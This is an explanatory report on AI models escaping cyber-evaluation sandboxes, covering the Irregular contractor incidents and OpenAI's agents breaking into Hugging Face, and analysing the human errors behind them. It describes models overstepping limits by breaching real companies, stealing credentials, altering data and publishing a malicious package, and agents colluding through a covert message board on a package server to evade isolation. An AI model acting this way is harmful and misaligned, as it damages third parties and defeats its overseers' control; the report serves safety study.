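# Human error and the containment of AI systems during safety testing

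## What does it take to seal off an AI test, and where can people get it wrong?

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, before releasing them. They run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A containment failure occurs when a model under test reaches or affects outside systems, whatever the cause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed such failures in 2026. In some cases the model broke through a defence, and in others it used a connection that somebody had left open or deliberately provided. People matter in every case because they choose the settings, write the instructions and decide whether an alarm deserves attention.

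### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A developer has to know what a model can do before deciding what protection it needs, which is why OpenAI tests models before release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In ExploitGym, one of the company's tests, AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) are given 898 real software vulnerabilities and must produce working attacks, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). In a more traditional format, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first hacking tests, in February 2025, used 40 such exercises.

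Released models have filters, called cyber safeguards, that block hacking. Testers usually switch these off, because otherwise they could not tell whether a failed attack was beyond the model's ability or blocked by a filter. OpenAI wants to estimate the most a model could do, and a score obtained with the filters on would not provide that estimate.

Safety training may still offer some protection. The Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents kept their safety training, although Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without it. But the protection is limited, because the model is prompted to attack, and if it believes its target is a practice machine, it has no obvious reason to refuse.

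Only the test environment is then left to contain the model. Anthropic wrote that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and added that those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Testers therefore remove a working layer of defence when they know least about the model's abilities. Nor does anyone follow every step of a run as it happens. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours in an AISI test from late 2026. When Anthropic looked back for signs of trouble, it had to go through 141,006 evaluation runs, each of them one attempt by a model at one task.

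### From the prompt to the logs

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI build their tests differently, but the parts are much the same.

A test begins with the task prompt, the written instruction to the model. It describes a scenario, names the objective and may set the scope, meaning the systems and actions the test permits. Somebody has to write down that scope and check that the prompt describes the environment accurately. In Anthropic's failed tests, the prompt did not limit where the model could search, and it wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Even an accurate prompt cannot close a connection. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, cautions organisations against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

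The model acts inside a test container, a computing environment that the testing software creates for a single run. OpenAI's containers could offer a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software. A person chooses which tools to provide and where each one runs. In Inspect, AISI's open-source testing toolkit, the main evaluation program handles the model's requests to use a tool, and whoever writes the tool has to send risky work, such as running code, to a sandbox, as AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation explains. The person setting up the container also chooses its network. *Designing a Malware Analysis Lab With REMnux*, a guide for people who study malicious software, says that a container has internet access through its host computer by default, so anyone who wants to seal it off has to remember to start it with networking off.

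The target is one or more practice machines, often set up to look like an invented company's network. Its builders choose the names, addresses and passwords and decide how the internal networks connect. Even experts can make mistakes in this setup. AISI built Zero Energy, its simulated company network, with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router still let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had internet access turned off in all runs, according to a statement in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error therefore spoiled the test's starting conditions but did not give the model access to the internet.

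The model usually runs outside the container, on specialised processors in a data centre or with an outside provider. A controlling program passes the model's commands to the container and returns the results. The test needs this link, so someone must decide which machine holds it and what else can travel along it. When AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a collection of its testing methods, it listed managing and auditing calls to model providers among evaluators' needs.

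Many tasks also require software that the container lacks. OpenAI did not want its containers contacting public software libraries directly, so it supplied packages through an internal Artifactory server. Some workloads could also read internet content through a centrally controlled web cache. Containers can reach a package server like this, and the server can reach the internet, so someone must keep it patched, restrict the requests it accepts and issue credentials for it. OpenAI gave many workloads a shared credential, and removed it from new workloads only after agents had used it to take over the server.

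A firewall surrounds these parts and filters traffic between networks. Its most important setting is outbound access, which controls whether a test machine can start connections to other networks. Under a rule of default deny, the firewall blocks every connection that nobody has expressly allowed. OpenAI's restrictions varied with the workload, since some runs were meant to have no internet access and others needed limited browsing or packages. Someone has to grant each exception, confirm from inside the container that nothing else gets through, and withdraw the exception afterwards. Colleagues complain when an engineer blocks too much and breaks the test, but they have no reason to complain when the engineer blocks too little, because the test runs smoothly.

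The last part is the logs, which include records of network traffic and a transcript of the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Logs can help stop an incident only if a person or a monitoring program reads them in time. Anthropic listed real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, along with carefully checking every internet path before the tests began.

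The sandboxing protocol AISI uses grades isolation separately for the tools, the host computer and the network. Strict isolation in one of these doesn't show that the others are strictly isolated. For example, a container that no program can break out of may still be connected to the internet.

### Why the wall is usually software

Most of these tests rely on logical isolation, in which software rules, such as firewall settings, separate machines that remain physically connected. An air gap is physical separation from other networks, with no cable or radio link. One wrong setting, even one made remotely, can undo logical isolation, whereas an air gap fails only when somebody makes a physical connection or brings a radio link within reach.

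Testers isolate tests with software mainly because the model, the packages and the researchers are seldom all in one place, so the work needs connections. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he questioned whether the added security would justify the expense. His objection concerns whole data centres, but a hacking test needs only enough hardware to run one model and its practice machines, so the cost argument is probably weaker for such tests than for training.

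After the July escape at OpenAI, outside opinion leaned towards stronger separation. Security experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the most powerful hacking abilities. In October, an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked developers to keep such models "airgapped" as the initial default. InfoCom explains this as disconnection from the internet, which is weaker than a strict air gap because a machine without internet can still share a network with the developer's other systems. The difference matters because OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

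OpenAI has since built a large store of saved web pages that its models can interact with offline, and it no longer gives its most advanced models live internet access during training. This removes one of the most common reasons to connect a model to the internet, but people still have to maintain the barrier around the store.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The remedy for an open connection often depends on what the person responsible was trying to do, which a purely technical description leaves out. James Reason, a British psychologist, sorted unsafe acts by the intention behind them in *Human Error* (1990).

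A slip is a sound plan carried out wrongly. For example, an engineer means to block outbound access for the test network but picks the wrong line from a menu and blocks the neighboring network instead. A lapse is a forgotten step, as when an engineer disables a firewall rule to debug a failed installation, gets the installation working, and never restores the rule. Disabling the rule may have been proper, but if company policy forbade it, the episode began as a violation and then became a lapse.

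Reason uses "mistake" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean that someone did what they planned but the plan was wrong. Suppose a team believes that hacking tests are always run offline, assumes that a contractor's machines are offline too, and decides not to check the connection itself. That is a mistake because the team acted on a false belief; nobody forgot the check, and no rule required it. In a violation, someone knowingly breaks a rule, as when a tester skips a compulsory connection check because the run is already late. The tester need not mean any harm, and their manager may quietly approve.

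Reason distinguished all four from latent conditions, which are weaknesses in design or organisation that go unnoticed until another event exposes them. For example, the template for new test machines might come from an old web project and leave outbound access on. Nothing happens for two years because the models under test are too weak to look beyond their target. Then, on a day when nobody does anything unusual, a stronger model gets stuck on its task and starts looking beyond the target.

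The scheme is harder to apply to a real incident than to invented examples. Anthropic attributed its open connection to a "misconfiguration" and to a "misunderstanding" with its testing partner. A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what the people responsible intended or believed, and a slip, a lapse or a mistake could produce one. "Misunderstanding" suggests a mistake in Reason's sense. If so, the two organisations did not know they had a firewall exception, and an automatic expiry date on exceptions, which works well against lapses, would have done little to help them.

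### What earlier writers expected of operators

Researchers worried about containment well before models could hack. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. An oracle can influence the world only through the people who read its answers, so persuasion was the natural fear.

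In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) worried that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. They cited an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and talked the people guarding him into letting him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others repeated the result. These were informal games between people, so they don't measure how often a model could do the same.

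The paper also makes a less dramatic prediction that has held up better. It warns that an air gap is harder to maintain than it sounds, because developers may create unintended connections when working around technical problems. It classes containment measures as light, medium or heavy according to how much they would hamper the work, and describes researchers of the time as unlikely to adopt anything beyond the light ones.

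A year later, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, the same three authors (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) said more about how this would happen. They expected that a container that clashed with researchers' tools, or was too tedious to configure, would work only until someone broke a critical protection to get past a limitation. They thought developers might ignore or disable a tripwire, an automatic shut-off, if it seemed to raise false alarms, and that high stakes would cause stress and therefore more mistakes. One figure is captioned "User error can negate most defenses". They had no data from real tests to support these claims, and offered them as a list of things to investigate.

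The 2017 paper assumed that very few people would need to deal with the system directly, so a laboratory could screen and train them carefully. That now looks too hopeful, because by 2026 the work involved many more people. Anthropic's incidents arose in the environment of an outside firm, Irregular, and at OpenAI on-call response staff judged whether an alarm should stop a test.

The review *On Controllability of AI* (2020) judged that isolating a powerful AI was unlikely to succeed. It cited a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no general procedure can decide whether running a given program will harm people. The proof builds on the halting problem, the established result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a program is changed so that it does something harmful once it finishes, a procedure that could always tell whether the changed program does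 harm could also tell whether the original stops. But the review concedes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Testers need to know only whether a particular machine has a particular connection, which a person can check.

### Three ways out

We can classify most escapes by asking whether the model had to defeat a defence and, if it did not, whether anyone had meant the path to be open.

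When the answer to both questions is no, people left a path open by mistake. The Claude incidents were of this kind. According to Anthropic, its models reached the internet through an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability. A model needs little skill to use an open path, so less capable models can pose this danger too.

Testers can also open a path on purpose. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets outside their task. The operators had set up the network as they intended, so any error was in judging what the agents would do with it, which Reason would class as a mistake.

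The remaining way out is for the model to exploit a software flaw. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through a previously unknown vulnerability in the package server. Administrators can't patch a flaw that nobody has found, but they can decide how much depends on a single server.

Actual cases often combine these routes. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the live internet by exploiting a misconfigured DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into network addresses. People had left the weakness there, but the model still had to work out how to use it. The July escape also combined routes. OpenAI had deliberately connected its containers to the package server so they could install software. In late June, a monitoring tool had picked up suspicious traffic from a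 test, and OpenAI's response staff had advised that the test could continue.

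## What happened when test machines were left connected to the internet by mistake?

The best documented cases of a connection left open by mistake come from one contractor, Irregular. The Israeli company builds simulated networks to test the hacking abilities of AI models before release. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reported that it had about 35 employees around the time the cases became public. Its clients included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, all of which have acknowledged that their models got out of its tests and reached real organisations' systems.

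### The four Claude incidents

The most complete evidence comes from Anthropic, which published one account on July 30, 2026 and a longer one in September. All four of its incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Each time, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available even though the prompt ruled it out. Anthropic wrote that neither company knew of this until its review in late July. The runs involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

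The earliest known case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model accidentally gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a separate misconfiguration in Anthropic's testing software. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. Between attempts, it explored its surroundings, found a way onto the internet and came across an outside party's machine. A file there held a password that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

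Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name was nearly identical to that of the invented company in a test. The model's task was to find a user's name in the invented company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the real business. It downloaded user records and chat histories, altered data, deleted a user's account, and stopped when the site's server no longer responded. Three other runs of the same test went similarly. Together, the four runs took application credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. The model also came across accounts on the site with names such as "ctf@example.com" ("ctf"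 usually stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there.

Claude Mythos 5's victims were organisations it had never targeted. Inside the simulated network, the model found a document telling new employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package under that name and published it on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. Instead, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One of those scanners still leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another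 package.

The last of the four involved an internal research model. Its target machine was set to shut down automatically after 24 hours, and did so while the model was still working. The model searched for the missing target, scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application by well-known methods. It downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the system remotely. Then it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. This was partly luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In other replays, Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone.

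The open connection was rarely the only fault. Someone had set a 24-hour limit on a machine that the model needed for longer, and someone had left an abort command that did not work. On an isolated network, errors like these would have wasted a run, but with internet access available, they gave a model with nothing left to attack a reason to look elsewhere.

The models also got out by three different routes. The container in the Opus 4.7 test had a direct internet connection. Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. The research model and the January model went through their target machines, which were online. Anthropic uses the word "misconfiguration" for all of these. Neither company has explained whether one wrong assumption about the environment produced all three routes or people made several separate errors.

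### How Anthropic found them

Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. It started on Thursday, July 23, and halted all its hacking tests the same day after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday, July 27, it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

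The earliest of those three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had existed for about three months, and Anthropic found it within a day or two once somebody asked the right question. Irregular has argued that such evidence is hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of behaviour that looks like an attack. That is a fair point about monitoring for suspicious conduct, but in a test that is supposed to be offline, contact with any outside address is a warning, whatever the model does there.

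Anthropic's figure of 141,006 counts the runs in which the company thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs contained the three incidents. Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives the number of runs in which the connection was actually open, so it is impossible to tell from the six how often the isolation was missing. An open connection could have gone unnoticed in any run where the model solved its exercise in the ordinary way.

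Anthropic had used an AI agent for the first search so that it could disclose quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the January case. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had been asked to review the incidents. Without that review, Anthropic might still have believed there were three incidents.

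It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which doesn't rule out milder ones. METR's own investigation was to run for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

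The incidents look more serious in Anthropic's September account than in its July one. In July it reported that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database, and in September it added that the model had changed and deleted records there. It also disclosed for the first time the stolen files and the remote-control script in the research model's case. Anthropic had earlier viewed the incidents as mainly operational failures. It now assigns part of the fault to the models, but still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. On September 10 it also corrected some details downward, cutting the malicious package's time online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour and the number of neighbouring systems that the research model had entered from several to one.

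Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing in July, only a week after it began looking. But because it published so quickly, its account gave the wrong number of incidents and an incomplete description of the damage. The other developers' early statements are much shorter and warrant at least as much caution.

### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI learned of its case on July 29 from Irregular, the contractor, which Anthropic had alerted two days earlier. In a disclosure on August 4, OpenAI (2026) described a capture-the-flag test much like Anthropic's. Testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI did not say which model this was or when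 the test took place. Irregular's audit was still under way and had so far found no effects beyond the site's own data.

Meta's case became public when the news site The Information published Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the outline and blamed the contractor, saying in a statement carried by Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* that a misconfiguration "by Irregular" had inadvertently given the model internet access. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) summarises the details Meta supplied later. The test took place in early July, before the model's release, and the model accessed information and changed a website's database. Meta's security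 staff reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

Press reports differed on when Meta found out. Financial Express reported that Irregular notified Meta immediately after the incident. That is hard to reconcile with a test in early July if, as Anthropic wrote, Irregular was unaware of the problem until the end of the month. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, Irregular alerted Meta after identifying the breach, which fits the other dates better.

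There is less evidence on Google, and it comes from press reports. EconoTimes cites a Wall Street Journal report in which Google confirmed that a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies during a test run by Irregular in May. Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* adds that the models stopped the attack when they identified the site as real. A longer Hebrew version of the report describes two failures also seen in the other cases. The model was practising on a fictional site and found a real company with a similar name, and Irregular's sandbox had an exit to the internet that nobody had defined. The model tried to get into one of the sites by guessing passwords.

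### What Irregular has said

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, Irregular wrote that all the public disclosures went back to the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, and that the cases were therefore "not materially separate incidents". It described one test in detail, in which the target shared its name with a real domain. The test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company gain access to a protected database. The instructions gave the model the target's name and internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the test environment. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real domain, usually late in the exercise and after hundreds of turns. In one case, a model reached another site with a somewhat similar name and collected credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

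Irregular's claim about a single scenario conflicts with Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Only one depended on a company's name; the incidents with the malicious package and the expired target machine did not. Irregular may have meant that one configuration error caused every case, but that is a different claim, and the difference matters to the organisations that the models broke into. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made this objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

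Irregular's explanation of the name is also unclear. It normally checks that an invented company does not overlap with a real company or website. In this case it blamed "human oversight", but it also wrote that the real domain was not widely known and warned that new domains keep appearing after a test has been designed. Woodward pointed out that these amount to a failed procedure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and that Irregular does not say which one applied. The second explanation is the weakest, because looking up a domain takes seconds and works as well for an obscure site as for a famous one. The lookup could fail if the real name differed slightly from the invented one, and Anthropic's later phrase "nearly identical" leaves that possibility open.

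Other critics were harsher. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that the monitoring problems Irregular described seemed like something to solve "before offering your testing services". The Record also noted that Irregular gave no total for the incidents, only words such as "several" and "a handful". It reported that Irregular had not said whether the affected third parties had been told, but Irregular did state in its post that it had made sure they were.

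Irregular wrote that it published the post after "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. At that time, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had come forward. Google disclosed its case, which involved a test in May, about a month after they did. Either Irregular did not yet know about the Google case in August, which would mean its review had missed an incident, as Anthropic's first search had, or it knew and did not count Google as a relevant customer.

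### "The same day"

Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, gave the clearest explanation of the cause at a conference in London on November 3. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports his explanation that an error had left the isolation controls configured differently from the plan "for the specific tests". The models had not subverted any safeguards, he said, and he also blamed time pressure. He said the fix was very straightforward and "It was solved during the same day where everything happened".

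The incidents happened on different days between January and July. The January incident came first, the earliest of Anthropic's other cases was in April, Google's was in May, and Meta's was in early July. The one day Lahav referred to was probably the day Irregular found out. Anthropic's notice reached Irregular on July 27, and Irregular wrote in August that it had resolved the issue before the first public disclosure on July 30. If Lahav did mean the day Irregular found out, the repair took hours, but the fault, or a series of similar faults, had gone unnoticed for about six months.

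The quick repair makes the delay harder to excuse. Irregular evidently had isolation controls that worked, but nobody there knew they were not in place. In Reason's terms, the open connection was a latent condition, and it did harm only when a model got stuck.

Time pressure explains some of this. Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for at least thousands of simulations across several models. Anthropic's affected runs took up to 34 hours of active work. If those runs were typical of the harder exercises, a single one could take half the time allowed, leaving people little chance to read the transcripts before the results were due. A three-day deadline can explain why an engineer skipped a check on one job, but not why nobody made the check between jobs for half a year.

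The accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular contain no sign that anyone disabled a firewall. Anthropic wrote that machines were left with live access, Meta's spokesperson said access was given inadvertently, and Lahav said controls were not set up as intended. These descriptions suggest that a protection was never put in place, but they are not detailed enough to rule out that an engineer removed a firewall rule and forgot to restore it.

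Bloomberg noted that Lahav had disclosed few technical details. Irregular has not said which setting was wrong, who was responsible for it or when it first went wrong. It also has not said whether the January connection was the same one that Meta's model used in July or whether people repeated the error with each new test. Lahav's phrase "for the specific tests" suggests that staff had to apply the controls each time, which would make a repeated error more likely. If so, correcting one test would not protect the next, and the company would need to make isolation the default. Irregular may have reached the same conclusion, because Semafor reported that it has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

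### Who could have checked

Irregular controlled the environment, and Lahav accepts that its controls were not configured properly. But Anthropic, the client, told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access, which only Irregular, the contractor, could control. Neither company's account mentions anyone responsible for checking that the statement was true. Each company may have assumed that the other was handling this. This is a guess, though it fits Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding.

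Irregular's way of working made such a misunderstanding easier. The company uses different test parameters for different threats, and argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers have it. Since it runs some tests online and others offline, someone has to decide whether to isolate the machines for each job, and whoever sets them up has to know what the client wants. Irregular has promised a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions and agreeing on them with the client, so the earlier process presumably left room for two people to interpret the same order differently.

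Either company could have discovered the internet connection with a simple check. Irregular's engineers could have tried to contact an outside address from each machine before a run. Anthropic could have done the same through the tools it gave its model, but it later acknowledged that it would have had to try every path. A check from the container alone would have exposed the connection in the Opus 4.7 test, but it might have found nothing in the research model's test, where the path led through the target machines. As a customer, Anthropic may not have known enough about Irregular's internal network to think of testing that path.

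Anthropic, which held the transcripts, conceded that it and Irregular could each have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. According to Globes, outside experts interviewed by CNBC said monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the tests. OpenAI and Meta look worse on this point than Anthropic because they learned what their own models had done from Irregular, not through whatever checks they had on outside tests.

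Laboratories hire firms like Irregular partly for expertise and independence that they cannot supply themselves, and a client that has to re-inspect everything loses some of that benefit. Elze's complaint and, more or less, Meta's first statement rest on the view that a client should therefore be able to rely on the specialist. But the client decides to hand over a model with its cyber safeguards switched off, and it is better placed than anyone to know how capable that model is. A contractor cannot judge how strong the containment has to be without that information. The trial also takes almost no time compared with a run that lasts a day or more, so the client gives up very little by insisting on it.

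Anthropic has taken the second position, at least in public, and says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Some politicians agree. In a letter of August 7, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) acknowledged that the misconfiguration was Irregular's but questioned Meta about its own containment, its detection of unusual activity and its rules for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions with outside testers, which suggests that it did not already have firm rules on all of these.

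### Why one error reached several laboratories

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google are competitors with separate staff and security teams, but they all relied on the same contractor in these tests, so their mistakes were not independent. OpenAI wrote that the related incidents at other laboratories came from the same testing environment, and an Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

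The developers shared exercises as well as machines. Irregular confirmed that the test using a real company's name had affected "a few" of its customers and that different models had targeted the same real domain. Several developers' models may therefore have broken into the company's systems, one after another, because a contractor had picked its name for an exercise. The "ctf" accounts that Opus 4.7 found on the site are consistent with this, but Anthropic does not know who created them, and its own other runs are an obvious possibility.

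Sharing a contractor makes results from the same exercise easier to compare, and a warning from one client can protect the others. In late July, Irregular passed Anthropic's warning on to OpenAI within two days of receiving it. The warning could have come a little sooner, since Anthropic stopped its own tests on July 23 and identified the incidents on July 24 but didn't notify Irregular until July 27. Nobody has said whether other clients' models were running in the same environment over that weekend.

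Before then, only Irregular could have seen the whole pattern. It tests unreleased models for rival companies, which have strong reasons to keep their transcripts from one another. It has since called for an agreed framework for sharing such evidence after an incident. A client that found one strange connection in its own logs could have taken it for a one-off. Irregular could have compared the January run with those of April and May and seen that models from different developers were getting out of its environment, but its staff would first have had to notice one case, and they did not.

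OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they still work with Irregular. Nevo, its chief technology officer, told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He said that it has 50 employees and also works with governments. The laboratories may be right to stay with a contractor that now understands this failure better than most of its rivals do, but any future mistake by Irregular could affect both of them.

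## Why did OpenAI's tests continue after staff saw warning signs?

OpenAI's staff noticed trouble with their package server three times in six weeks, and testing continued or soon resumed each time. At Irregular, by contrast, nobody noticed the open connection for about six months. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test got onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, and from July 11 to July 13 they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI used only for internal research did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, played a smaller part.

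### Late May: one team sees agents online

The problems started in training, weeks before the hacking test. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online from a container with no internet access. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory, the package server, but failed. On May 12, another agent with a missing file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. By the next day, others had found such notes and begun adding their own. They could write to the server because OpenAI had given them a shared credential. The notes grew into a message board connecting agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

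On May 26, agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what it did with the information. The company could have cut the server's internet connection while it looked for the cause, although this would have interrupted any work that needed new packages. It describes no repair before July 5, 40 days after May 26.

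Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet. The leaders who handled the server's failure in July did not have all the relevant information, so what the team knew was of little help when the company had to decide whether testing was safe.

The delay also affected the research model, which OpenAI trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment that were out of bounds, and that some had earned rewards for doing so. Wiping the server afterwards could not remove what the model had learned.

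### June 27: the right diagnosis and the wrong advice

On June 26, agents working on the ExploitGym hacking test took administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something inside OpenAI's research network was running a port sweep, a systematic search for ways into other machines. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

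OpenAI has given no reason for this advice. The responders had established that the agents were moving through the company's network and talking to one another, and either fact meant that the isolation had failed. Perhaps the responders thought a port sweep was normal in a hacking test, but the agents were supposed to attack only their assigned targets.

The responders may not have known how far the agents had got. OpenAI reports finding the administrator takeover only on July 5. But the agents had created two administrator accounts on the evening of June 26, so checking the server's user list would probably have revealed the accounts. Pausing the run to check would have taken some time away from testing. The tests continued, and the agents kept their access for another week and gained the ability to run commands on the server.

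Four days after the alert, an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, described a very similar danger in a public talk. According to the technology news site The Stack, he warned that models might try to take full control of a machine "in an overzealous fashion" while trying to help. His remedy was to run each sandbox as a small virtual machine, which separates it more strongly from its host. That would have done little about a server the sandbox was allowed to contact. Still, the talk shows that some people at OpenAI had thought about the kind of danger the on-call staff faced.

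### July 5 to 7: a fast repair and a fast restart

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. An alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised user, tools for running commands and changes to the server's configuration. They took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt server was running at 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident.

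The team repaired the compromised server well. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths, limited the requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Two groups of employees had seen the board before the July incident, one in late May and the other on June 27. Without this information, the July incident looked like a break-in through a particular flaw, and closing the flaw was a sensible response. If the employees' observations had reached them, the leaders would have known that agents had been misusing the server for weeks and in several ways, and they might have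 asked whether sealed tests should be able to reach it at all.

On July 7, OpenAI approved a restart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that researchers then launched several large ExploitGym experiments involving at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC. Roughly three hours later, at 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public website.

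The full-scale test was the first serious trial of the repair, though OpenAI had more cautious options. It could have begun with a few agents and watched the server, or installed the necessary packages in advance and done without the server. It could also have used its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the written reasoning a model produces as it works. These monitors already covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. On July 20, after the attack, OpenAI blocked these environments from Artifactory and initially denied outbound access to every workload. It could have taken the same steps on July 7, though they would have slowed research.

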